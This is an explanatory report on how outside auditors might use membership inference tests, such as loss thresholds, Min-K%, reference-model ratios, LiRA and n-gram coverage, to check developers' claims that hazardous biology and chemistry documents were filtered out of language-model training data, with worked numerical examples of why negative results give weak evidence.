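# Testing from outside whether hazardous documents were kept out of a language model's training data

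## The claim to be checked and the idea of testing a model for its training data

Some developers of large language models say publicly that they remove documents on dangerous subjects, mainly biological and chemical weapons, from their models' training data. Outsiders can rarely see that data, but they can usually query the finished model. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built statistical tests to detect traces of particular documents in a model's behaviour. The question is how far an auditor could use such tests to check a developer's claim.

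In this report, a hazard filter is the step that removes dangerous documents from a corpus before training. An exclusion claim is a developer's statement that it did not train on certain documents or kinds of document.

### How text gets into a model, and how a filter takes it out

At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs passages from a huge corpus through the model in batches. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that came next in those passages more probable. Any trace of a document lies in the combined effect of these adjustments, because the model stores no list of the documents it was trained on.

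OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, states that the company's current flagship was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source. Developers usually train on a dataset that large about once. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) describe a single pass, or epoch, as standard practice, partly because models soon start to overfit on repeated text. One pass is an average, since a page copied across dozens of sites can slip past deduplication and appear several times, and developers deliberately repeat some material that they value.

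*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of a hazard filter. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with and without one. To build a blocklist, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-relevant biology. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's accompanying post, also called *Deep Ignorance*. The filter first searches every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents containing at most one term pass without further checks, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents pass this way. The others go to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which gives each document a probability of being unsafe. The filter drops documents that score above a threshold. Because string lookups take little computation and leave so few documents for the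 classifier, the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

Both stages make mistakes. A hazardous document that avoids the listed terms never reaches the classifier and goes straight into training. The leak rate is the share of documents meant for removal that end up in training anyway. A developer can lower it by filtering more crudely, but this also removes harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to do so in the stricter of their two versions, which removes everything the blocklist catches. In the last phase of training, where the mix leans towards instructive and specialist text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier reviewed what the blocklist had caught.

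Two developers could both truthfully say that they filtered out biothreat material, even if one removed nearly twice as many documents as the other. "We removed hazardous biology" might mean that the developer dropped every document its filter scored above the threshold, which only requires the software to have run correctly. It might also mean that no document an expert would call hazardous went into training. That is a much stronger claim, because it also requires the filter to have identified hazardous documents correctly. An auditor has to know which claim the developer is making before choosing documents to test.

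Some filters complicate the question further by removing only parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as the domain to be forgotten. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, this produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning roughly that a filtered model would need 7,000 times as much computation to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one. After such filtering, a paper may still be in the corpus without its most hazardous paragraphs. Whether the developer excluded that paper then has no yes-or-no answer, so an auditor would do better to ask about specific passages.

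### What developers have published

OpenAI made one of the more specific claims in August 2025, when it released two models whose weights anyone can download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from an earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) repeats the claim and adds that several biology-related datasets were downsampled by a factor of about two. A document from one of those datasets therefore had perhaps an even chance of staying in, so finding it in the model would not contradict OpenAI's statements.

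An outsider who has the weights can compute the exact probability either model assigns to any text, which is about the best access an outside tester could hope for. But the claim gives the outsider nothing specific to test, because it comes without a list of removed documents, a count, a threshold or a definition of "hazardous".

Anthropic has published more about its method. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document in a pretraining corpus for harmful CBRN content and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Before filtering, they compared several classifiers on synthetic documents using the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Claude 3.5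 Sonnet, prompted with a description of forbidden content, reached 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

Those scores are poor evidence that the filters missed only a few per cent of harmful documents. When the team added the better-scoring classifier as a second step after the small one, the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to measure F1. The filter they settled on, the small model alone, lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The post describes an experiment and makes no claim about any Claude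 model that Anthropic has released. It doesn't identify the removed documents or give their share of the corpus.

The documentation for the newest models is vaguer. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company filtered the training data through its processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". The corresponding section for GPT-5, a year older, at least mentioned safety classifiers against "harmful or sensitive content", though OpenAI's example was sexual material involving minors. The European disclosure for Astra adds that the text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and that OpenAI screens for content that is illegal under EU law. A virology paper in a journal is ordinarily legal, even if it could help someone cause harm, so screening for illegal content would not remove it.

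In its Transparency Hub summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes the filtering for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as "deduplication and classification" but does not say what the classification was meant to detect. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 has one sentence on removing illegal content and does not mention CBRN documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the filtering for that 2025 model as "safety filtering".

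In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta links filtering to safety from misuse, saying that the protections in its Muse Spark model begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". Muse Spark still scored 88.4 on WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge of bioweapons. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists scores of 88.7 for GPT-5.4 and 90.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test. Muse Spark's score doesn't show that Meta's statement is false, because the statement doesn't specify a subject, and a model can learn the answers to such questions from documents that no filter targeted. But the statement would be equally compatible with a score of 30, so it gives an auditor very little to test.

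*Deep Ignorance* is the exception because its makers released the corpus, the filtering code and the models. Anyone can search the corpus for a given paper, and needs a statistical test only if they doubt that the released corpus is the one the team used. Commercial developers do not let outsiders search their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep their pretraining secret for competitive reasons and out of worry about copyright (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She said of filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

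### Looking for a document in a model's behaviour

Membership inference is the attempt to determine, from a model's behaviour alone, whether a given document was in its training data. Documents in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Most tests assume that a model assigns a slightly higher probability to a text it was trained on than it would have without that training.

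Take a line from a village newsletter: "The raffle raised £412 for the bell ropes." Suppose that a model which has never seen the newsletter gives the words "raised", "412", "bell" and "ropes", each in its place, probabilities of 0.30, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.) The logarithm of such a probability is the token log-probability, and nearly every test starts from it. Here the four natural logarithms are −1.20, −6.21, −4.61 and −3.00, with an average of −3.75. Now suppose that the developer had included the newsletter in training. "Raised" was easy to guess and stays at 0.30, but the other three creep up to 0.003, 0.012 and 0.06, and the average becomes −3.56. With the sign reversed, this average is the model's loss on the text:

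loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T tokens, of log P(token | the tokens before it)

The simplest test that Duan and colleagues consider computes the loss and calls the document a member if the loss falls below some threshold.

The auditor has only one model and one number. A loss of 3.56 might mean that the model was trained on the newsletter, or only that village newsletters are much alike. A standard copyright notice that the model had never seen in that exact form would get a far lower loss than the raffle text, whether or not the raffle text was in the training data. Loss varies between texts by much more than one pass of training on a text changes it, so most of the ingenuity in this field has gone into estimating how surprising a document would have been to the model without that training.

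Two other approaches address the weakness of evidence from a single document. Dataset inference pools the faint signals from many documents to decide whether a developer trained on the collection as a whole. A canary is a random or invented text that someone plants in data before training, so that any trace of it in a model must have come from training on that text.

### Counting the errors

To learn how good a test is, a researcher needs documents whose status is already known. Suppose there are 100 members and 100 non-members, and that at a certain threshold an imaginary test gives these answers:

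| | Test answers "member" | Test answers "non-member" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 members | 30 | 70 |
| 100 non-members | 5 | 95 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags as members, here 5%. Power, or the true positive rate, is the share of members that it detects, here 30%. A laxer threshold raises both. The same test might then detect 50 of the members and wrongly flag 20 of the non-members, so power can be interpreted only alongside the false positive rate.

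Researchers often summarize a test's performance with the AUC (the area under the curve that plots power against false positive rate), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is also the fraction of all pairs of one member and one non-member in which the member has the score that looks more like membership. If that happens in 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs, the AUC is 0.6. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

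An AUC can mislead because it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. A test that identifies ten members with certainty but does no better than chance on the other ninety has a mediocre AUC, even though its results for those ten are reliable. Duan and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 1%.

That preference for few false alarms comes from what people wanted the tests for. Membership inference was developed in privacy research. If a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients' records, anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the data learns that the person has cancer. As Duan and colleagues recount, researchers have since used the same methods to look for copyright violations and for benchmark questions that leaked into training data. Like the privacy attacker, the novelist who suspects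 that a developer used her book wants to prove use. A false alarm would ruin her case, while a miss would only leave her without proof. A developer who says it left a document out is claiming the opposite, and an auditor who wants to confirm that has to worry about the 70 members in the table that the test missed.

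## Why a test that finds nothing does not show that a document was excluded

Suppose a developer says it left a virology paper out of its training data, and an auditor tests the paper and gets a score on the "non-member" side of the threshold. With the tests available today, that result adds little support to the developer's claim, partly because the tests are weak and partly because researchers designed them to answer a different question.

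### Reversing the burden of proof

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, which the tester rejects only if the data would be very unlikely under it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) consider an author who accuses a developer of training a model on her work. They imagine that the developer collected her document, x, with its other data and flipped a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The coin stands for an accident of web crawling, or for a filter. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted x, and unless the author can show that the model's behaviour would then be very unlikely, the developer gets the benefit of the doubt.

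In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test single documents and whole collections, and presume that neither was in the training data unless there is evidence that it was. When their method lists the suspicious documents in a collection, it caps the expected share of false accusations on the list, because the list might support legal action. It does not cap how many training documents the list leaves out.

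When the claim is that a document was excluded, this arrangement favors the developer by default. A test that ignored the model and always returned "non-member" would have a false positive rate of zero, and every developer would pass it.

A conventional test assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't provide evidence for that hypothesis, as the biologist Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. In his made-up example, a researcher compares the heart rates of red deer while walking and while rutting, and finds no significant difference (p = 0.245). This doesn't show that the rates are the same. To show that they are close enough, the researcher has to reverse the test and reject the null hypothesis that the rates differ by at least 10 beats per minute, the smallest difference that would matter. Halsey gives two versions of the deer data with the same non-significant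 p-value. The reversed test rejects this hypothesis in one version and is inconclusive in the other.

An auditor can also reverse the membership test by making "the developer trained on x" the null hypothesis. The auditor then rejects it only if x gets a score that documents rarely get from models trained on them. The test must now rarely miss a document that the developer trained on, and false alarms matter less.

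### Models that nobody can train

Either way round, someone has to know how often the test goes wrong, and Zhang and colleagues argue that for a commercial model nobody can. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the batches, so a developer who trained twice on the same data would get two slightly different models and two slightly different scores for x. The false positive rate for x is therefore a probability over models:

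false positive rate = P(the score of x counts as "member"), over models trained without x

In a laboratory, researchers can train many small models without a given document and count how often the test still reports that the document was used. An outsider cannot do this for a production model, because they do not know the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the retraining even if they did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a membership test on an ordinary document cannot prove that a developer used it.

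The usual substitute is to run the test on other documents known to be non-members, typically because they appeared after the developer had collected its data. Newer documents differ from older ones in topic and style, which can distort the comparison. The substitution would be questionable even without that difference, because it averages over many documents for one model, whereas the false-alarm rate is defined over many models for one document. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a "bad" model. Suppose models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, but always have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never raises a false alarm on those other documents, but it wrongly flags x half the time.

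This standard may seem too strict, since doctors rely on tests whose error rates are averages over patients. Niu and colleagues also prove that their method controls false accusations, provided that the tested documents and the known non-members are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the two groups differ systematically only in membership. That assumption is doubtful for a published text, because other pages in the training data may quote or discuss it.

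Zhang and colleagues are concerned with accusations and do not take up exclusion claims. Their argument has a mirror image, though, which follows from their own definition of power:

power = P(the score of x counts as "member"), over models trained with x

The miss rate is one minus this number. To bound it for a particular document x, someone would have to train many models with x in their training data. An outsider can't do this for the reasons already given, and a further difficulty here is that somebody considered x too dangerous to train on.

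As a substitute for measuring how often a test would miss a particular document x, evaluators can take documents known to be in the training data ("members") and count how many the test detects. But a test could catch every known member and still miss x half the time. There is some evidence that detection is this erratic. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports, for individual training documents, the chance that an attack correctly identifies them as members. The standard deviation of these chances averaged 0.143, large enough for the verdict on a document to change with the random seed and the particular model under attack.

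The known members are also likely to differ in kind from x, because they passed the developer's filter and x supposedly did not. An auditor might instead use texts copied so widely that any developer must have trained on them, but repetition makes a text easier to detect. Or, if the weights are public, the auditor might train the model a little further on x and check whether the test detects it. That would probably make the test look more sensitive than it is as well, since *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* finds that documents are easier to detect when the model was trained on them recently.

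When canaries are chosen at random, testers can calculate how often a canary absent from training would score suspiciously well. They can't calculate in the same way how often the test would miss a canary that was in the training data, because that depends on how strongly the model responds to such a canary, which has to be measured.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose, all the same, that the auditor has a believable figure for power. The value of a negative result then follows from a formula that doctors use. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a paper on interpreting medical tests, defines the negative likelihood ratio, which in the terms used here is:

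likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate)

The negative likelihood ratio is the rate at which members (documents in the training data) test negative, divided by the rate at which non-members do. Multiplying the odds of membership before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a negative result. A ratio of 0 would therefore rule membership out, and a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

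In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted thousands of documents into a model's training data. With one threshold for all documents and a false positive rate of 1%, their main test detected 3.8% of the documents that the model was trained on once. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is therefore 0.962/0.99, or about 0.97, which means that a negative result is almost as likely for a document the model was trained on once as for one that was excluded.

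If an auditor starts each of 10,000 audits with a 10% suspicion that the developer trained on the document, and that estimate is accurate, 1,000 of the documents are members. The test misses 962 of them and correctly returns "non-member" for 8,910 of the other 9,000. Of the 9,872 negative results, 962 are wrong, or 9.7%. A negative result therefore lowers the auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 9.7%.

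A positive result from the same test would be far more informative. The test would correctly flag 38 members and wrongly flag 90 non-members, so a positive result would raise the probability that a document was in the training data from 10% to about 30%.

The other figures in the table come from refinements Banaei and colleagues tried and papers they inserted eight times. The last row gives the power an auditor would need.

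| Setting | Power at 1% false positives | Likelihood ratio | 10% suspicion falls to |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen once, one threshold for all documents | 3.8% | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| Seen once, scores scaled for noise | 8.8% | 0.92 | 9.3% |
| Seen once, a threshold for each kind of document | 16.5% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| Seen once, both refinements | 31.4% | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| Seen eight times | 79% | 0.21 | 2.3% |
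| Needed to reach 1% | 91% | 0.09 | 1.0% |

To lower the probability from 10% to below 1%, the test must miss fewer than 90 of the 1,000 members, so its power has to exceed 91%. Banaei and colleagues report no power close to that for documents seen once. Their figures are also higher than a real auditor should expect, because they compared the model with a nearly identical one trained without the inserted documents, which no real auditor would have. Their figure for documents seen eight times is rough because it rests on only about 100 pairs of documents. All of these figures are averages over many documents, so the problem described above arises when an auditor applies them to a single document.

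The 10% is also invented. A real auditor would have to base a starting suspicion on something, perhaps what is known about the leak rate of similar filters, and might reasonably distrust the result. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the starting suspicion. Halsey cites a convention under which data are moderately strong evidence for a hypothesis if they are 8 times as probable under it as under its rival, and strong evidence if they are 32 times as probable. A negative result from the best single-exposure test is about 1.4 times as probable for a non-member as for a member.

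The threshold used to judge the tests was chosen to protect developers from false accusations. Under the reversed null hypothesis, the auditor would choose a much laxer one that misses only 5% of members. The effect of this change depends on the whole distribution of scores. As a rough guide, suppose that members' and non-members' scores follow two bell curves of equal width, separated just enough to give the AUC of 0.767 that Banaei and colleagues measured for their main test. A negative result would then reduce a 10% suspicion that the document was included to about 2%. But the test would also flag about 73% of non-members, so roughly three in four honest developers would fail to get a negative result. The bell curves are also a crude assumption, since they predict a power of about 10% at a 1% false positive rate, while the measured value was 3.8%.

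### This document, this list, this kind of content

How damaging a missed member is, and what a positive result would prove, depends on what the developer said it excluded.

The narrowest claim concerns one document, as in "We did not train on this paper." Only that paper's presence in the training data refutes it. A suspicious score may not be enough, because the model may have been trained on something very similar. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard audits do not distinguish between these cases, so a high score from the model alone is not valid proof that the exact text was used. The developer and the auditor also need to agree beforehand on what counts as the paper. If the developer trained on a blog that reproduced the paper's methods section, they may disagree about whether the claim is true.

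A developer might instead publish a list and say that it trained on none of the documents on it. A single member is enough to refute this, so the claim is more exposed than a claim about one document, and in principle easier to catch out. Confirming it is harder. Epidemiologists face a similar task when they want to declare a population free of an infection, and they already use the reversed null hypothesis. In *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, the null is that the infection is present at or above a chosen level, the "design prevalence". The calculation allows for a test that misses infected individuals and sometimes flags healthy ones:

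P(a random individual tests positive) = prevalence × power + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

A list of 200 hazardous papers with a design prevalence of 5% would include ten leaked papers. Using the test with 3.8% power, the auditor should expect about 2.3 flags, with 0.38 from the ten leaked papers and 1.9 from the other 190. If the developer had trained on none of the papers, the auditor should expect 2 flags, so counting flags could not distinguish the two cases. With 31.4% power, the auditor should expect about 5 flags instead of 2, which begins to be useful. Methods that pool the papers' scores can do better than counting flags.

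The auditor can at most conclude that the leak rate on the list is below some stated level. According to the *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty that a population is free of infection would require a perfect test on every individual. Unlike a vet, who usually can't test all the cattle in a country, an auditor can test every document on a list, but no test is perfect. To show that none of 200 papers leaked, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that exactly one did, and one leaked paper barely changes the expected number of flags.

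Most of the statements developers have published, such as OpenAI's about gpt-oss, concern a kind of content rather than a particular document. Read as a claim that no hazardous text went into training, such a statement is false if even one hazardous document got through, including one the auditor has never heard of. The same high score on a test for a particular paper could therefore mean different things for the two claims, because a near-duplicate in the training data would refute the broader claim without refuting the claim that the original paper was excluded.

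A negative result for one version of a document does not show that other versions were excluded. Duan and colleagues found that small changes to a text can make a test classify it as absent from the training data even though it closely resembles a text that is present. An auditor could therefore test the journal version of a laboratory protocol, correctly find that it was not in the training data, and miss the preprint, the translation and the lecture handout that the developer did train on. If the developer claimed only to have removed documents that its filter scored above a threshold, an auditor who found a hazardous document in the training data would still have to run that filter on it and get a score above the threshold to refute the claim.

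## How a single document is scored

To test the virology paper, or any other document, an auditor needs a score that tends to be higher if the developer trained the model on it. Researchers have proposed many such scores, which differ mainly in how they adjust for text that is easy or hard to predict whether or not the model trained on it.

This example uses the sentence "The choir keeps spare hymn books in the boiler room" and counts each word as one token. The table gives invented log-probabilities from the model under test (the target) and from a reference model (a comparable model trained without the sentence).

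| | The | choir | keeps | spare | hymn | books | in | the | boiler | room | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target | −1.5 | −8.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −6.2 | −0.2 | −3.30 |
| Reference | −1.5 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −6.4 | −4.1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −6.9 | −0.2 | −3.46 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.16 |

### Scores from the target model alone

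The target's loss on the sentence is 3.30, which means little by itself. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* that a threshold on loss alone tends to produce many false positives among easily predicted texts.

A cheap correction uses zlib, a common compression program:

zlib score = (sum of log P over all tokens) / (bytes in the compressed text)

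The zlib score divides a document's total log-probability by its compressed size in bytes, though some versions use the mean log-probability instead. Suppose a page that repeats one safety warning twenty times has a total log-probability of −60 and compresses to 100 bytes, while a news article with as many tokens has a total of −300 and compresses to 500 bytes. The page's loss is a fifth of the article's, but both have a zlib score of −0.6. This corrects for literal repetition, but a string of clichés that never repeats itself is easy for a language model to predict and hard for zlib to compress, so it still looks like training data.

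Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, concentrate on the hardest words instead. They reason that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is:

Min-K% = the mean of log P over the k% of tokens with the lowest log P

They settled on k = 20 after trying values from 10 to 50 on one model. In the example, 20% is two tokens, "choir" and "boiler", so the score is (−8.0 − 6.2)/2 = −7.1. The reference model's score is −7.6. Training on the sentence would have moved Min-K% by 0.5 but the overall mean by only 0.16, because the mean includes words like "in" and "the" that are easy to predict without that training. A document full of improbable tokens, such as a paper packed with strain names and catalogue numbers, can get a low Min-K% even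 from a model trained on it.

Min-K%++ takes account of how predictable each position was. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) gives the formula for each token as:

z = (log P(token) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn at random from the model's predictions at that position. The score is the mean of z over the k% of tokens with the lowest z. Suppose that after "boiler" a model gives "room" a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each. If the text continues with one of those ten, z is −3.0. If after "the" the model instead gives 50 words a probability of 0.01 each and another 100 words 0.005 each, a word with a probability of 0.01 has a z of +1.0, because it is one of the 50 most probable words.

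According to *Gap-K%* (2026), the idea behind Min-K%++ is that training leaves a document's tokens near local peaks of the model's likelihood. To compute μ and σ, the auditor needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, so an interface that returns only the log-probabilities of the document's own tokens is not enough. Banaei and colleagues also tried a simpler version called surprise, which averages log P − μ over all tokens without dividing by σ. It did about as well as Min-K%++.

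Mattern and colleagues estimate a text's difficulty from slightly altered copies, which they call neighbours:

neighbour score = loss of the document − mean loss of its neighbours

A strongly negative score suggests membership. For the choir sentence, neighbours might have "stores" for "keeps" or "furnace" for "boiler". If their mean loss were 3.42, the score would be 3.30 − 3.42 = −0.12. Mattern and colleagues generated 100 neighbours per text, each with one word replaced, using BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They only partly obscured the original word, because with the word fully hidden, BERT might propose an antonym that fits the grammar just as well.

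The method assumes that a model trained on neither the original nor its neighbour would assign them similar probabilities. This is doubtful for technical writing. Replacing one reagent with another may make a sentence chemically wrong, and a model that learned chemistry from other sources will assign it a lower probability. The original then appears to have been in the training data when it wasn't.

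### Scores that use reference models

The more direct way to measure difficulty is to ask how probable the document is under another model:

reference ratio = mean log P under the target − mean log P under the reference model

For the choir sentence, this is −3.30 − (−3.46) = 0.16. The difference is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. These invented numbers make the method look better than it is, since Banaei and colleagues measured an average effect of about 0.02 for documents seen once.

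The accuracy of the test depends heavily on the reference model. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on news summaries and tried several references at a false positive rate of 1%. A reference trained on other summaries from the same news categories detected 18.9% of the training summaries, but one trained on different categories detected only 4.9%. Shi and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as the reference, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for the 65-billion one, but two such models have probably had much the same training data. If both were trained on the virology paper, the difference between their scores for it shrinks and the paper looks excluded. An auditor checking an exclusion claim therefore has to know that the reference model's developer left the paper out, which may be as hard to establish as the original claim.

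Banaei and colleagues also divide the reference ratio by its estimated standard error. This standardised ratio is the score "scaled for noise" in the earlier table of detection rates:

standardised ratio = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √T)

T is the number of tokens, reduced somewhat because neighbouring tokens are correlated. The differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.237. Without the reduction in T, the standard error is 0.075 and the standardised ratio is about 2.1. The same average difference gives a larger ratio when it is consistent across many tokens than when it comes from one or two words.

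A single reference model cannot show how much a document's loss varies from one training run to the next. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, estimates this variation by training many reference models, some with the document and some without it. The tester computes the document's loss under each one, fits one bell curve to the losses from models trained with it and another to the losses from models trained without it, and compares the heights of the two curves at the target's loss:

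LiRA score = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

Suppose the choir sentence has an average loss of 3.35 in models trained with it and 3.45 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 3.30, the score is 2.7, meaning that this loss is 2.7 times as probable if the developer trained on the sentence as if it did not. A loss of 3.50 would give a score of 0.37, which favours exclusion. Of the scores described here, only LiRA separately estimates the loss to expect if a document was included. An auditor needs that estimate when the null hypothesis is "the developer trained on x".

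Training the reference models takes an enormous amount of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study of erratic detection cited above. They trained each reference model on a random half of a pool of documents, so each document was in the training data of about half the models, and the same models could be used to test every document. They settled on 128 reference models per experiment because doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

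An "offline" version of LiRA uses only models trained without the document. It measures how unusual the target's loss would be if the developer had excluded the document, so it can test a claim that the document was included but can't estimate how often the test would miss an included document. A related attack called RMIA needs fewer models. It divides the target's result for the document by the average result from the reference models, and does the same for a large set of other texts. Its score is the share of those texts that the document matches or beats on this ratio. Hayes and colleagues found that RMIA outperformed LiRA with 4 to 16 reference models but did worse with more.

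### Setting the threshold

In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents held out of training had an average standardised ratio of 3.2, because the extra training on other documents had made them more predictable too. A ratio of 2.1, though statistically significant by textbook standards, is below that average. The usual one-sided cutoff for a 1% false positive rate, 2.33, would have flagged 48% of the held-out documents.

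Testers set thresholds using documents they know were in the training data (members) or were not (non-members). To allow 1% false positives, Banaei and colleagues ranked the scores of 4,832 non-members and put the threshold at the 49th highest, which leaves 48 above it. With fewer than 100 non-members, a single false positive exceeds 1%, so the threshold has to be the highest non-member score and depends on one document. An auditor who wants to miss no more than 5% of members would set the threshold from the scores of known members. With 200 of them, it would be the eleventh-lowest score, which leaves ten below it.

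Shi and colleagues looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They took 100 excerpts from each of 100 books: 50 that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. They chose the score threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly, then applied it to 100 other books. In nearly 90% of those books, more than half of the excerpts were classified as part of the training data. But memorised books, like widely copied texts, are unusually easy to detect.

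The known documents also have to resemble the one under test. About 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted was scientific papers from the preprint site arXiv. Training on the inserted text raised the mean log-probability of held-out arXiv papers by 0.042, but that of held-out posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange by only 0.007. A single threshold for the whole mixture has to be high enough to exclude the arXiv non-members, so few StackExchange members reach it. With a separate threshold for each source, the reference ratio detected 52.0% of the StackExchange posts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers.

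A hazard filter could cause the opposite shift. If a developer removes most virology from the corpus, the model will probably become worse at predicting virology in general, including the few papers that leaked through. An auditor who set the threshold using ordinary biology might then wrongly conclude that a leaked paper was excluded. To set it using virology, the auditor would need virology documents known to be in or out of the training data, and a good filter leaves few that are known to be in it.

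### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models return generated text without the log-probabilities of a document that a user supplies. For this case, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, test whether the model can reconstruct the document. They give it the first half, ask it to continue, and sample 50 continuations, or 100 for books. For each continuation they compute:

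coverage = the share of tokens in the real second half that lie in a run of at least L tokens also found in the continuation

The document's score is the highest coverage among the samples. Suppose the prompt is "The choir keeps spare hymn", the real ending is "books in the boiler room", and L is 3. The continuation "books in the vestry cupboard" shares the run "books in the" with the real ending, so its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. The continuation "books in a locked cupboard" shares only two words in a row, fewer than L, so its coverage is 0. A model can match a short common phrase even if it wasn't trained on the sentence, which is one reason the score needs a threshold.

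Coverage distinguished excerpts of famous books from excerpts of books published after 2023 with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 for three GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 Turbo, it distinguished Wikipedia articles written before 2017 from those written after March 2024 with an AUC of 0.84. Both results may partly reflect other differences between the older and newer texts. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, the AUC was only 0.57 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.55 for GPT-4o. For Pythia and OLMo, two open model families with published training corpora, the AUC was 0.52 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and the scores based on log-probabilities did little better.

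The method worked better on fine-tuning data, which is used in later training to teach a model to follow instructions. The AUC on this data was between 0.72 and 0.85 for the TÜLU models. Coverage also generally did better than DE-COP, an earlier text-only test that shows the model a real passage among three paraphrases and asks it to pick the original. All the OpenAI models in these experiments are several generations old.

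A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline to continue a paper on enhancing a virus, and a refusal has a coverage of about zero whether or not the paper was in the training data. An auditor would have to count refusals as missing results, or get access to a version of the model without refusal training.

The next table lists what each score requires besides the document. Nearly all the scores also need a threshold, which is set using similar documents already known to be in or out of the training data.

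| Score | What the auditor needs | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Log-probabilities of the document's tokens | Nothing |
| zlib | The same | Repetition |
| Min-K% | The same | Dilution by easy tokens |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position | Predictability of each position |
| Neighbours | Log-probabilities for the document and about 100 altered copies | Difficulty of the passage |
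| Reference ratio | Log-probabilities from the target and one reference model | Difficulty of the document |
| Standardised ratio | The same | Difficulty, and noise between tokens |
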